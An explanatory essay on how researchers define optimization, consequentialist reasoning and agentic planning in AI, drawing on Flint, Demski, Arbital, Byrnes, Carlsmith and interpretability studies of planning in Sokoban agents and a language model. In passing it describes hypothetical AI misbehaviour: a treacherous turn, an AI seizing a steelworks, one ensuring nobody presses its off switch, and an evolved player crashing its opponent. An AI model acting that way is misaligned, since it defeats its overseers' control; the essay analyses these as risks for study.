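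A ranking also leaves out *how much* better one outcome is than another. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes definitions based on a ranking alone as quite limiting for this sort of reason. Utilities would capture these differences, but they have no natural unit or zero point. Multiplying them all by 10, or adding 100 to each, doesn't change what an expected utility maximizer chooses, so it shouldn't change the score.

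*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to get around this by measuring every outcome by its gain over the worst one. The score is −log₂ of the fraction of the expected gain that comes, by default, from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. With three equally likely outcomes worth 10, 9 and 0, reaching the best scores −log₂(10/19), or 0.93 bits. If we add a fourth outcome, worth −1,000, that can never happen, the gains become 1,010, 1,009 and 1,000, and the same achievement scores 1.58 bits. The impossible outcome moves the score up, toward the 1.585 bits that the ranking alone would give, although the post states that such an outcome can make the score arbitrarily low. The proposal fails either way, because a score should not depend on something that cannot happen.

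The researcher John Wentworth connects utilities with bits in a different way. He converts a utility function into a probability distribution that gives exponentially more probability to better outcomes, and shows that maximizing utility is then equivalent to making the world easier to describe in a code based on that distribution. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows that an action with three more "bits" than another on this score has three more units of expected utility, so doubling the utility scale doubles the optimization power. The post ends without a measure that meets its own requirements.

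Some papers use nearly the same phrase for something else. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), "optimizing power" is a setting on an idealized process that shifts probability toward more valuable states. In an example with four states, a setting of 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 1 the two better states become more likely, and at 10 only the best one does. Raising the setting also raises the average score in bits, but if the four states start out equally likely, that score can't exceed 2 bits, while the setting has no upper limit.

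### Systems that recover from disturbance

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) uses a system's ability to recover from disturbances as the test for optimization, instead of the improbability of the result. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way.

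One of Flint's examples is a program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct the change and the program still arrives at the right answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result. A ball rolling in a valley also passes the test, because it ends up at the bottom even if someone pushes it. Billiard balls fail because moving one changes where they all come to rest, and a satellite fails because a push leaves it in a new orbit.

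The test sensibly does not count a bottle cap as an optimizer, an example that the researcher Daniel Filan used against earlier definitions. A cap keeps water in a much smaller region than the water could otherwise occupy, so a measure based on improbability would count it as one. But the cap does nothing to bring back a water molecule that someone moves outside the bottle.

Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball rolling down a valley stops if it hits a barrier halfway. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so adding the robot lets the system withstand more kinds of disturbance. It also makes the system fragile in a new way, because a tiny change to the robot's memory could disable it. A different tiny change could reverse the robot's goal, and it would then carry the ball uphill just as reliably. Flint calls this "retargetability".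 A tree has little of it, because growing leaves of another shape would require changing the genes in all its cells at once. Software has a lot, which helps developers but also means that a small error can give a program the wrong target without making it less able to reach that target.

The tree also shows that optimization does not need an optimizer. It grows back after someone cuts it off at the trunk, but it isn't divided into one part that optimizes and another that is optimized. The research group Dovetail uses "optimizer" only when one can attribute the optimization to a particular region. It treats agents as a special type of optimization process that is in some sense "trying" to make the changes.

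Whether a forest fire counts as an optimizing system under Flint's test depends on how the observer describes the forest. If the description lists which trees have burnt, a forest of a thousand trees has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, and from almost any starting point the fire tends toward the one in which every tree has burnt. Putting out one patch makes little difference while the trees around it are alight, but a wide river stops the fire. On this description, the fire is an optimizing system, though not a very robust one.

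Another description gives the position of every atom. Ash, smoke and hot gas can be arranged in vastly more ways than living trees, so the supposed target is larger than the set of configurations the fire starts from, and the fire does not meet the definition. *The ground of optimization* uses similar reasoning to exclude the universe as a whole, since the disordered state that the universe drifts toward covers nearly all its possible configurations. The definition does not settle which description to use, although the list of burnt trees is the one that matters to people fighting the fire.

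Yudkowsky's formula has a similar problem with the fire. Under a ranking that puts burnt forests first, the forest's destruction scores about 10 bits if the forest had a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this summer, but almost nothing if the default already includes a lit match in dry grass.

A later reviewer of Flint's essay argues that its concept of optimization is too broad to mark out the danger from AI. In this sense, bacteria optimize for infection and runaway global warming optimizes for higher temperatures, but the remedies for these are very different from the remedies for AI. The reviewer suggests that an agent is an optimizer that also learns. It can steer a range of environments without knowing in advance which one it is in. A fire can't do this, and neither can the square-root program.

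### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) argues that people should distinguish two things called "optimization". A selection process tries out candidates, gets feedback on each and outputs the best one it has found. A control process gets only one attempt, and each step affects what it can do next. Demski's standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has to use its sensor readings to steer as it flies. A later post, *Control vs Selection*, describes searching for the same target with a device that can teleport its user to any point in space and back. This is selection, because the user can inspect many places before choosing one.

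A score in bits is more objective for selection than for control. In selection, the candidates and the standard for judging them are explicit, so an observer can compare the winner with a candidate picked at random. In control, a guided missile flies only one path, so to score it an observer has to decide what other paths it could have flown and how likely each would have been without guidance. The observer may also have to infer the goal, since a controller need not contain an explicit statement of one.

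Confusing selection with control does the most harm when controllers are themselves produced by selection, as they often are in engineering and nature. Suppose an engineer tests 1,024 bottle caps, each of a different design, and keeps the one that leaks least. This selection scores 10 bits of optimization power, but the chosen cap then sits on its bottle without sensing or adjusting anything. The 10 bits measure the engineer's selection and don't give the cap any ability to steer.

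Training a neural network is selection on a far larger scale. The training program repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors, and ends with a combination that random choice would practically never hit. This makes the program a very strong optimizer of weights, but the network it produces may not be an optimizer itself. Flint classes a network that identifies faces in photographs as an AI system but not an optimizing system. The network calculates its answer in one pass from the image to the name, without trying out and comparing several answers, and it does not push anything in the world back toward a target.

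Other products of selection do steer outcomes. Natural selection has produced plants, which Demski compares to very complex thermostats. They achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings, with no apparent representation of a target and no search. A chess program goes further and searches through possible moves during each game. Strong training could in principle produce a system like the cap, the plant or the chess program, so a further argument is needed to show that it will produce a model that seeks goals.

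A system that does no searching can still be dangerous. Demski suggests that a trained system more like a thermostat or a plant might steer powerfully toward the wrong thing. It would not *plan* a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. Demski adds that nobody understands such systems well enough to be confident about this.

A controller's success at search can differ from its success in the world. Levine's delivery drone might compare 1,024 routes and pick the best one, using a map that labels a highway as the customer's address. Measured as selection on that map, the drone scores 10 bits. But it delivers the pizza to the highway, so it scores about 0 by the customer's ranking of actual outcomes. Demski regards confusing selection with control as a version of mistaking the map for the territory.

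Demski has no precise definition of the distinction between selection and control. One candidate is that only the final result matters in selection, while every step matters in control. Natural selection doesn't fit this definition, because it is obviously selection, yet every step seems to matter. *Selection vs Control* also raises the possibility that the two words might name ways of analysing a system instead of kinds of system. On that view, a chess program is a controller when we analyse how it does against an opponent, and a selection process when we analyse how it compares moves.

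The score of the language model that writes a business plan depends on what the observer ranks. The model gets a huge number of bits if the observer ranks texts, but none if the observer ranks profits and nobody carries out the plan. The coding agent has an effect outside the conversation, because it produces working software that would not otherwise have existed by the end of the week. Optimization power measures only that effect, so the agent's score is the same whether it worked out a design, copied one or stumbled on the answer after a million failed attempts, and whether it aimed to produce working software or only to pass the tests. To predict what the agent will do if someone tries to stop it halfway, an observer needs to know how it chooses its actions.

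## Consequentialist cognition as choosing actions for their forecast results

One way to choose an action is to work out where it leads. A traveller who doesn't like airports may still go to one today because it will get her to Oxford tomorrow. Arbital uses a trip like this to explain consequentialist cognition, which it breaks down into four abilities:

1. Forecasting, or at least guessing, what different actions would lead to.
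2. Ranking the possible results from worst to best.
3. Searching for actions whose forecast results rank high.
4. Outputting the actions that the search finds.

Suppose a chess program is comparing three moves, and the opponent has two sensible replies to each. The program scores every resulting position in pawns, counting a knight as 3 and a queen as 9.

| Program's move | Score after one reply | Score after the other | Forecast |
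|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes knight | −6 (opponent takes the queen) | +3 (opponent overlooks it) | −6 |
| Castle | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Push a pawn | 0 | +1 | 0 |

The program assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, so its forecast for each move is the lower of the two scores. Castling has the best forecast, so the program castles. With only three moves, the program can compare them all. A real game has far too many lines of play for that, and much of a program's strength depends on which ones it skips.

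Any of the steps can fail while the others work. If the program ignored the opponent's reply, it would score the capture at +3 and lose its queen because its forecast was bad, even though its ranking was fine. If its forecasts were accurate but its ranking were reversed, it would choose a move that it predicted would lose the queen.

A ranking of outcomes is enough only if the forecasts are certain. Suppose the program forecasts a 90% chance that this opponent will overlook the threat to the queen. The capture is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−6), or 2.1 pawns on average, which is more than castling can ever bring, so the program should capture. If the chance is only 50%, the capture is worth −1.5 pawns on average and the program should castle. The outcomes rank the same in both cases, so the choice depends on how far apart their values are and how likely each one is. Arbital therefore adds that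 an agent with uncertain forecasts needs a utility function as well as an order of preference.

The claim that an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would try to improve its own intelligence depends on all four steps. It assumes that the AI can forecast the results of improving itself, that the forecast is "more paperclips", that the AI ranks outcomes by their number of paperclips, and that it chooses the action with the highest-ranked forecast. A paperclip machine with no representation of its own program would fail at the first step, so the claim would be wrong about it.

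If a system does all four steps well, its results are easier to predict than its actions. Someone watching a much stronger chess player can predict who will win but not the next move. Arbital argues that as a program becomes strongly superhuman, descriptions such as "it tries to control the centre" stop adding anything to "it makes the moves that win". A reader, Eric Rogstad, doubted this. He imagined two superhuman programs, one with the daring style of the former world champion Mikhail Tal and the other with the cautious style of Tigran Petrosian, and an expert who could tell them apart. The two views are compatible if several moves often win equally well, because style can then decide among them. Arbital's claim is about positions where the style and the win call for different moves, and a program that followed its style there would play worse.

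### Backward chaining and reasoning across domains

The chess program searches forward from the moves it can make. Backward chaining starts from the desired result and finds what would bring it about, then what would bring *that* about, until it reaches something the agent can do now. An example from Arbital, told in reverse, starts with a chess player who wants milk. She could get it at the supermarket if she had a car, and she could rent a car if she had money. Winning the tournament would bring prize money, winning this game would help her win the tournament, and a certain move would win the game.

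Working backward from a goal can greatly reduce the amount of searching. In a chess position where each side has about 30 legal moves, searching forward through the next two moves by each player means considering 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences. Someone who wants milk can instead start by asking where they could get it, a question with only a few useful answers.

Döhl reported in 1970 that chimpanzees can do something similar. The experimenter locks food in a transparent box, puts the key to it in a second transparent box, and so on for five boxes. Another five boxes form a chain that does not lead to food. The chimpanzee must then choose between two keys, one for the start of each chain. Chimpanzees can learn to choose the right key, which they can find by tracing the keys back from the food.

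The milk example also crosses domains, from chess to money, cars and shopping. A chess program could not predict that winning leads to a prize, because its model contains pieces and squares but no prizes. The model also does not contain the computer's power switch, so the program can never forecast someone turning it off. Arbital describes an AI that could learn many domains and follow chains of events between them as the start of a consequentialist "about the real world".

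Such reasoning is hard to block with individual prohibitions. If the rental office is closed, the chess player can borrow a car or take the bus. According to Arbital, when developers prohibit one harmful way for an advanced AI to reach a goal, the next-best way will often be a very similar one that they did not prohibit.

### Competence without forecasts

Arbital calls a system a pseudoconsequentialist if it acts in some ways as if it chose actions for their results but makes no explicit forecasts. Natural selection is the main example. A program that learns the video game Pong by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, may be another. It can repeat whatever won in similar positions before, without a model of what happens when the paddle moves up. A rat that has learned a maze may likewise just repeat the turns that led to food last time.

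These systems act as they do because of past results. While the environment stays the same, what worked before will work again, and an observer may see no difference between these systems and ones that forecast. The difference shows when the environment changes, as it did when the rules were reversed for Shah's two tic-tac-toe players. Similarly, natural selection gave people desires that used to lead reliably to children. Contraception broke that link, but the desires remained. People who use contraception do forecast, since they choose it for the effect they expect it to have.

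If someone swaps the controls in Pong so that "up" moves the paddle down, a player that only repeats past successes will lose until enough losses have retrained it. A player that forecasts can adjust before it loses a point if it knows about the swap. If it doesn't know, it fails too, like Levine's drone with the wrong map. Failure after a change is therefore weak evidence that a system makes no forecasts. A better test is whether the system adapts when it knows about the change but hasn't yet experienced the results.

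A process that makes no forecasts can still find strategies outside the domain its designers had in mind. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, describes a graduate student who used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful candidates, to produce a player of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. The player requested moves so far away that the opposing program crashed, and it won by default. Nothing in this process had to forecast the crash. Players that happened to cause one won, so the algorithm kept them. The chess program cannot exploit its opponent's computer because its search covers only the board, whereas the evolutionary algorithm selected players by their actual wins, including those that came from crashes.

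Evolution produced many animals that learn from rewards before it produced any that could foresee distant results. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) argues that an animal could in principle want only to reproduce and work out everything else from that. But such an animal would have to foresee, for instance, that a child who eats fatty food now will live through the winter, and no nonhuman brain can do that. Evolution instead produced brains that find fatty food rewarding. The reward comes quickly enough for the animal to learn from it, but the taste for fat can persist after it stops being useful.

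Natural selection eventually produced humans, who reason explicitly from consequences. Arbital cites this as a reason to worry that optimizing anything hard enough may produce consequentialist cognition somewhere inside the result. This outcome isn't inevitable, since natural selection also produced plants, which don't reason about consequences.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that only two explanations work for how an AI finds the rare actions that achieve something difficult. Either it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them, or it has learned to imitate skilled humans. Byrnes puts today's language models mostly in the second group.

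*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) shows why with made-up numbers. A language model with random weights might produce a correct proof of a difficult theorem with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Training on human text might raise that to 0.1%, and all the later training, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to 30%. Learning to predict human text would then contribute about 156 bits of optimization power, and everything afterwards about 8. One reader of the 2026 post replied that developers now use more and more reinforcement learning, which should make Byrnes less sure of this. The 8 bits also matter more than their number suggests, because they take the model from almost always failing to succeeding nearly one time in three.

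Even if Byrnes is right about where the ability comes from, a model trained by imitation may still reason from consequences. Arbital points out that an AI that imitates a person reasoning this way has to represent that reasoning somewhere. A coding agent trained on programmers' writing, for example, may predict that changing one function will break another, and so choose a different fix. Arbital similarly notes that many proposals for using an oracle involve asking it for plans that people then carry out, so the oracle still has to work out what actions would lead to.

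### Three meanings of "consequentialism"

The four steps describe a way of reasoning, but writers also use "consequentialism" for outcome-focused motivation, as when *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* discusses "long-term consequentialist motivations". In ethics, consequentialism is the theory that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. An agent can have any of these without the others.

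A driver who never exceeds the speed limit, even on an empty road where speeding would hurt nobody, can still forecast the traffic on several routes and choose the fastest. Her rule removes some options, and she chooses among the rest by their expected consequences. Keeping a rule can also require forecasts. Someone who has promised to be at a wedding by noon, and who thinks promises bind whatever the results, still has to work out which train will get him there on time.

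An agent can forecast results well without choosing its actions by them. A witness may foresee that her honest answer will let a guilty man go free, and give it anyway because she will not lie under oath. Choosing by forecast results is also different from accepting consequentialism as an ethical theory. A doctor who accepts the theory may follow a checklist in an emergency without weighing up results, because she believes checklists save more lives than her own calculations would. A chess program selects moves by their forecast results but has no ethical theory.

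These ambiguities cause misunderstandings. In replies to readers of *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes explained that "consequentialist" there describes what an agent ultimately wants, not how it makes decisions, which is nearly the opposite of Arbital's usage. *Foom & Doom 2* originally stated that Yudkowsky and others expect superintelligent AI to care *only* about future outcomes. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had never said this, and Byrnes added a note saying that this might be a misreading.

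The difference matters because arguments about power-seeking depend on a system that cares about outcomes as well as forecasting them. A chess program reasons from consequences, but nobody expects it to seek power outside the game.

### Preferences about the future and other preferences

Byrnes's *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021) divides preferences into two kinds. An agent with preferences over future states compares two courses of action by the state of the world after they are finished, and typically long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. Byrnes imagines a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another and then back again. If she cares which pizza she ends up with, she is wasting money. If she enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, she is buying cheap entertainment. (Byrnes uses her in a dispute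 about whether coherent preferences imply the pursuit of goals.)

The distinction depends on whether the thing the customer cares about comes after the course of action or during it. The waiter's running comes during it, even though it is still in the future when she places her order. Someone who cares about the state of the universe in both 3000 AD and 4000 AD has preferences purely over future states in Byrnes's sense, because both dates come long after the action is over. One commenter thought the contrast was misleading, since preferences about whole histories are still preferences about consequences in the physical world. The distinction is also hard to apply to an agent that never stops acting, because every state it brings about is partway through some course of action.

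Byrnes draws this distinction because of corrigibility, which in this narrow sense means that an AI lets people switch it off or change its goals, doesn't push them toward or away from doing so, and repairs the off switch if it breaks. Byrnes doubts that preferences purely over future states can produce this. An AI that wants humans to *end up* in control could take power from them now and give it back much later, which an AI that wants humans to *remain* in control could not do.

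As a sketch of an alternative, Byrnes describes an AI that scores each plan on two things: how well the plan fits the idea that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips, and how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control. It then combines the two scores, perhaps by a weighted average. Suppose it has three plans, each scored out of 10:

| Plan | Paperclips | Humans remain in control | Equal weights | 90% weight on paperclips |
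|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seize a steelworks | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Buy steel and report to the owners | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Ask permission for every paperclip | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.8 |

The AI buys its steel when its two preferences have equal weight, but seizes the steelworks when paperclips get 90% of the weight. Only its preferences differ between the two cases, not its ability to forecast. The example supports Byrnes's claim that consequentialism, as a motive, is not all-or-nothing. It also shows that adding a second preference doesn't guarantee safety if a large enough gain in paperclips can outweigh it. A rule that rejected any plan scoring below 8 on control would avoid this problem, and Byrnes allows for something more complicated than an average.

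Critics in the comments had deeper objections. One argued that control depends on what *would* happen if people pressed the off switch, and that an AI that only wants pressing and shutting down to go together could satisfy itself by ensuring that nobody ever presses it. Another complained that Byrnes had not expressed "humans remain in control" mathematically, and that researchers who had tried harder to formalize corrigibility had failed. Byrnes answered that people plainly use concepts such as "going to the football game" without anyone knowing how to formalize them. The post was meant to rebut the claim that this line of research is doomed, not to present a finished plan. Byrnes has since become somewhat more sceptical of the approach.

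It is also uncertain whether mixed preferences would last. *Foom & Doom 2* considers three reasons why they might give way to preferences purely over future states:

- **Competition between AIs.** An AI that cares only about future outcomes will be better at achieving them and might outcompete the rest. Byrnes expects a single AI to become dominant, and thinks that it could get there and stay there with mixed preferences.
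- **Conflict within one AI.** As the AI reflects, its preferences about outcomes might override the others. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong, because it treats the other preferences as rules that the AI grudgingly obeys while looking for loopholes. A person who sincerely wants to be a good friend puts all their intelligence into being one.
- **Training.** Training favours whatever earns the most reward, and in the limit that may be an AI that pursues reward and nothing else. Byrnes finds this argument "real and scary" for AI that learns as brains do, but thinks a different type of reward could avoid the problem.

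A commenter gave a stronger version of the argument about internal conflict. An AI that objects to personally committing murder has no particular reason to build a successor with the same objection, whereas an AI that wants more people to be alive does have a reason to pass that preference on. Byrnes replied that a preference can be about the world without being only about the distant future. For example, an AI that wants people to keep power continuously would want its successors to respect that too. This reply answers the objection for preferences of that type, but not for the many human scruples of the form "I will not do this".

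Wanting several things at once does not by itself make an AI safe. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* argues that an AI that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips. To be safe, the mixture has to include something like sincere compassion or helpfulness.

Byrnes's best evidence that mixed preferences are compatible with great ability is that people have them and still invented rocket engines. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) offers an explanation. An 18-year-old who plans to be a doctor in 15 years takes a chemistry class now. Although the plan looks far ahead, Byrnes argues that the student is motivated today mostly by pride in the plan and by other people's approval, real or imagined. Similarly, someone saving for a car feels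 good about saving long before getting the car. This is a hypothesis about the brain, and Byrnes admits that the details of the mechanism are unclear. If it is right, people can reason years ahead while their motives keep them close to what others would approve of. Byrnes expects an AI built on reinforcement learning to lack this kind of motive unless its programmers put it there, which nobody yet knows how to do.

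## Agentic planning as making and carrying out plans

Once a student has decided to become a doctor, she can turn to smaller questions, such as which chemistry class to take, without reconsidering every career each morning. An agent can choose an action by its forecast results in a moment, but a plan has several steps and has to last until the final one.

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking concerns systems that plan. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* treats agentic planning as nearly the same thing as agency, but stresses planning because people use the word "trying" loosely. People who might say that a microwave is trying to warm their food are less tempted to say that it plans to.

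The model for the definition is a kind of human thinking, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. Carlsmith describes this thinking as having two parts:

- (a) using a model of the world that represents how actions cause outcomes
- (b) selecting actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria, such as the planner's objectives

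A system can be good at predicting the results of actions but bad at finding the right actions to try. *IMWM* (2026) compared two planners with the same world model and search budget. The first accurately predicted the results of the actions it tried, but there were so many possible actions that it never tried one that reached the goal. The second also had a network trained on demonstrations to identify promising actions. It searched among those and reached the goal.

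### How close is close enough

People dispute whether even humans really do (a) and (b). Pulling a hand away from a hot stove is a reflex, and much of everyday life may be more like that than like planning a trip. Carlsmith answers that humans do something close enough to (a) and (b) that others can predict their behaviour, at least sometimes, by assuming that they do both. The same standard applies to AI, and it requires no particular algorithm or form of representation. A system that meets it may still differ from a "real" planner, but by definition not in ways that affect those predictions.

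A system made of simple rules can also count as a planner, since all complex thinking consists of simpler steps. So Grace's house-tidying machine could still count even though it is made of reflexes. But if it walks into the furniture after the sofa is moved, it resembles a planner only in familiar situations, like Shah's tic-tac-toe player with its table of moves, and doesn't resemble one closely enough to count.

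Carlsmith also doesn't require the system to have an explicit objective function (a formula inside it that scores outcomes) or to be usefully describable as an expected utility maximizer. Its objectives can be complicated or short-term and can change with the circumstances. A coding agent that aims only to finish today's job, and will have a different aim tomorrow, can still be an agentic planner.

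An agentic planner doesn't have to plan all the time. It may have no objectives until someone gives it a task, and it may plan only to choose a single action. It can consist of many interacting programs, none of which plans on its own. It doesn't need to be able to modify itself or keep learning, and its plans can be about something internal, such as how to divide its computing effort. Even a system that can only answer questions may qualify. Observers may find it hard to tell whether a system is planning.

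Carlsmith counts as an agentic planner MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game, such as chess or Go, and uses it to plan its moves. AlphaZero, AlphaGo and probably various self-driving cars also qualify. Thermostats, bottle caps, forest fires, balls rolling downhill and randomly twitching robots do not. A working thermostat can get a perfect score for goal-directedness, and a fire can have a lot of optimization power, but neither uses a model of the world to choose what to do.

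AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, is harder to classify. It carries out complex, flexible strategies over long periods, but Carlsmith considers it an open question whether the system does anything close to representing the long-term consequences of its actions and acting on that basis. Writing a business plan isn't enough to show that a language model is an agentic planner.

The definition includes many harmless systems, such as AlphaGo, whose world model covers only the board. The first premise of the power-seeking argument therefore requires strategic awareness as well as planning.

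### What a plan adds to a forecast

On Carlsmith's definition, agentic planning requires little more than consequentialist cognition. A chess program that discards all its calculations after each move and starts again still counts as a planner. The philosopher Michael Bratman has a more demanding idea of planning, in which a plan involves a commitment by the agent.

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, calls people "planning creatures". They settle questions in advance, sometimes by picking one of several equally attractive options. Suppose a traveller's forecasts and preferences favour neither the 9:40 train nor the 10:10. Once she has settled on the 9:40, she can order a taxi for nine and tell a friend when to meet her. Changing trains would then mean changing those arrangements too.

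Plans also have to fit together in a way that desires do not. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, even if he knows there isn't time for both. But it would be irrational for him to *intend* to do both, because the purpose of intentions is to coordinate a person's actions, and no workable plan could include both.

Another of Bratman's examples separates planning from goal-directedness. A player who can use both hands equally well plays two video games at once, guiding a missile toward a target in each. The games are linked so that it is impossible to hit both targets, and the player knows this. Each target is hard to hit, so it makes sense to try for both. An observer could predict the left hand well by supposing that it is after one target, and the right hand by supposing that it is after the other. The behaviour is therefore goal-directed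 toward two outcomes that can't both happen. But the player can't sensibly plan on hitting both targets, for instance by deciding how to spend two rewards. (Bratman uses the case to argue that people don't always intend the exact thing that they do intentionally.)

Most plans are partial. According to *Rational Planning Agency*, a partial plan settles some questions about the future, raises problems about how to carry it out, rules out some possible solutions and guides action. If Arbital's traveller has decided to fly to Oxford tomorrow, she has to work out how to get to the airport, and she can turn down an invitation for tomorrow without considering how much she would enjoy it.

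Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning*, sketched a design for an artificial agent in which a major role of plans is to limit how much further reasoning the agent has to do. A coding agent with a week-long job needs a similar limit, because it would never finish if it reconsidered which programming language to use every time it wrote a new function.

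A planner also has to check whether its plan is working. In lecture slides on artificial agents, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) list tracking the success of one's intentions as part of what intentions involve. If the train to the airport is cancelled, the traveller can look for a bus without reconsidering the whole trip, but she should reconsider it if the airport closes. An agent that reconsiders its plans too easily has to repeat deliberation that the plans would have saved, while one that never reconsiders them carries on with plans that can no longer succeed.

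An agent can be committed to a plan before doing anything observable to carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. A measure of goal-directedness based on what she has done so far would not detect her intention. Researchers may have to look inside a system to find out whether it has such a plan.

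### Planning that nobody programmed

MuZero plans because its designers gave it a search procedure and had it learn a model of the game to search in. Other systems, such as Arbital's Pong player, learn by "model-free" reinforcement learning, in which the designers supply neither a world model nor a search procedure. This might suggest that model-free agents don't plan.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Earlier work had found that agents of this type solve more puzzles when they get extra time to compute before moving, which suggested planning but could have had another cause. Bush and colleagues counted the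 agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and was influenced by them when it acted.

They first looked for plans with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square, one set of probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes performed far better than probes given only the board, so the network was representing its own future moves. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

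The researchers then watched the agent extend these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some puzzles it began with an obvious route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the routes became steadily better predictions of what it would later do.

To find out whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 400 puzzles that each offered a short and a long route. In 200 of them the agent chose a route for walking to the boxes, and in the other 200 it chose a route for pushing a box. It normally took the short one. The researchers altered the agent's internal activity so that it represented "never" on squares along the short route and the relevant direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if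 the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random changes of similar size.

| Layer of the network | Agent walks the long way | Same, random change | Box goes the long way | Same, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

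This is strong evidence that the agent acts on its plans. The evidence that it *evaluates* them is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples of the agent revising a route. The agent also began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the stage of training when its plans became readable, which is further evidence that it plans.

In a later study of a similar Sokoban network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that parts of the network's memory, which they call path channels, store the directions in which the agent and the boxes will move. Erasing what the 59 path channels carried over from one step to the next reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to a random 37 of them reduced it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the network's 37 other channels.

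Some of the network's weights encode how each move changes a position, which gives the network some of the causal model in Carlsmith's part (a). The network uses these weights to extend a route one square at a time. At an obstacle it produces negative values, which spread back along the route and delete its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues used this understanding to get the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 one by making the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong. They found the same kind of mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately.

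"Model-free" describes how designers trained an agent, and the agent may still have learned a model. Sokoban suits this type of network unusually well, because the network's memory is laid out like the board and it computes in several rounds before each move. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a second game and in a different type of network, but leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

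### Choosing the rhyme before the line

The same question arises for language models, because their basic training teaches them only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). A model could write a rhyming couplet by improvising until the end of the second line and then looking for a word that rhymes, or by choosing the final word first and writing a line that leads to it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which of these Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, was doing. They trained a more interpretable stand-in for parts of the model, made of 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognizable concept or word. They used the stand-in to form hypotheses, then tested them by changing activity inside the original model.

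Their main example begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote that line. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and wrote different words leading up to it.

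The researchers could also make the model aim for a word it would not otherwise have chosen. In 25 other poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its next line with that word 70% of the time. The line usually led up to the word. For example, a poem about boxes of books continued with shelves of stories, "vibrant and green". In the carrot poem, the change worked only when they made it at the line break.

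These results fit, on a very small scale, the forward and backward reasoning in Arbital's account of consequentialist cognition. They also support Carlsmith's suggestion that a language model might plan while it composes text. But the plan is only about the text, so a model that plans its sentences while writing a business plan isn't necessarily planning to make the business succeed.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either their method missed the features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. The method also worked on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those.

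### Do other language models plan?

Three studies from 2026 looked for similar planning in models that anyone can download. They disagree partly because they use different criteria for planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word both causes it to write that word and shapes the words that lead up to it. They argue that finding a future word in a model's activity is not enough, because a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable future words but no need to plan.

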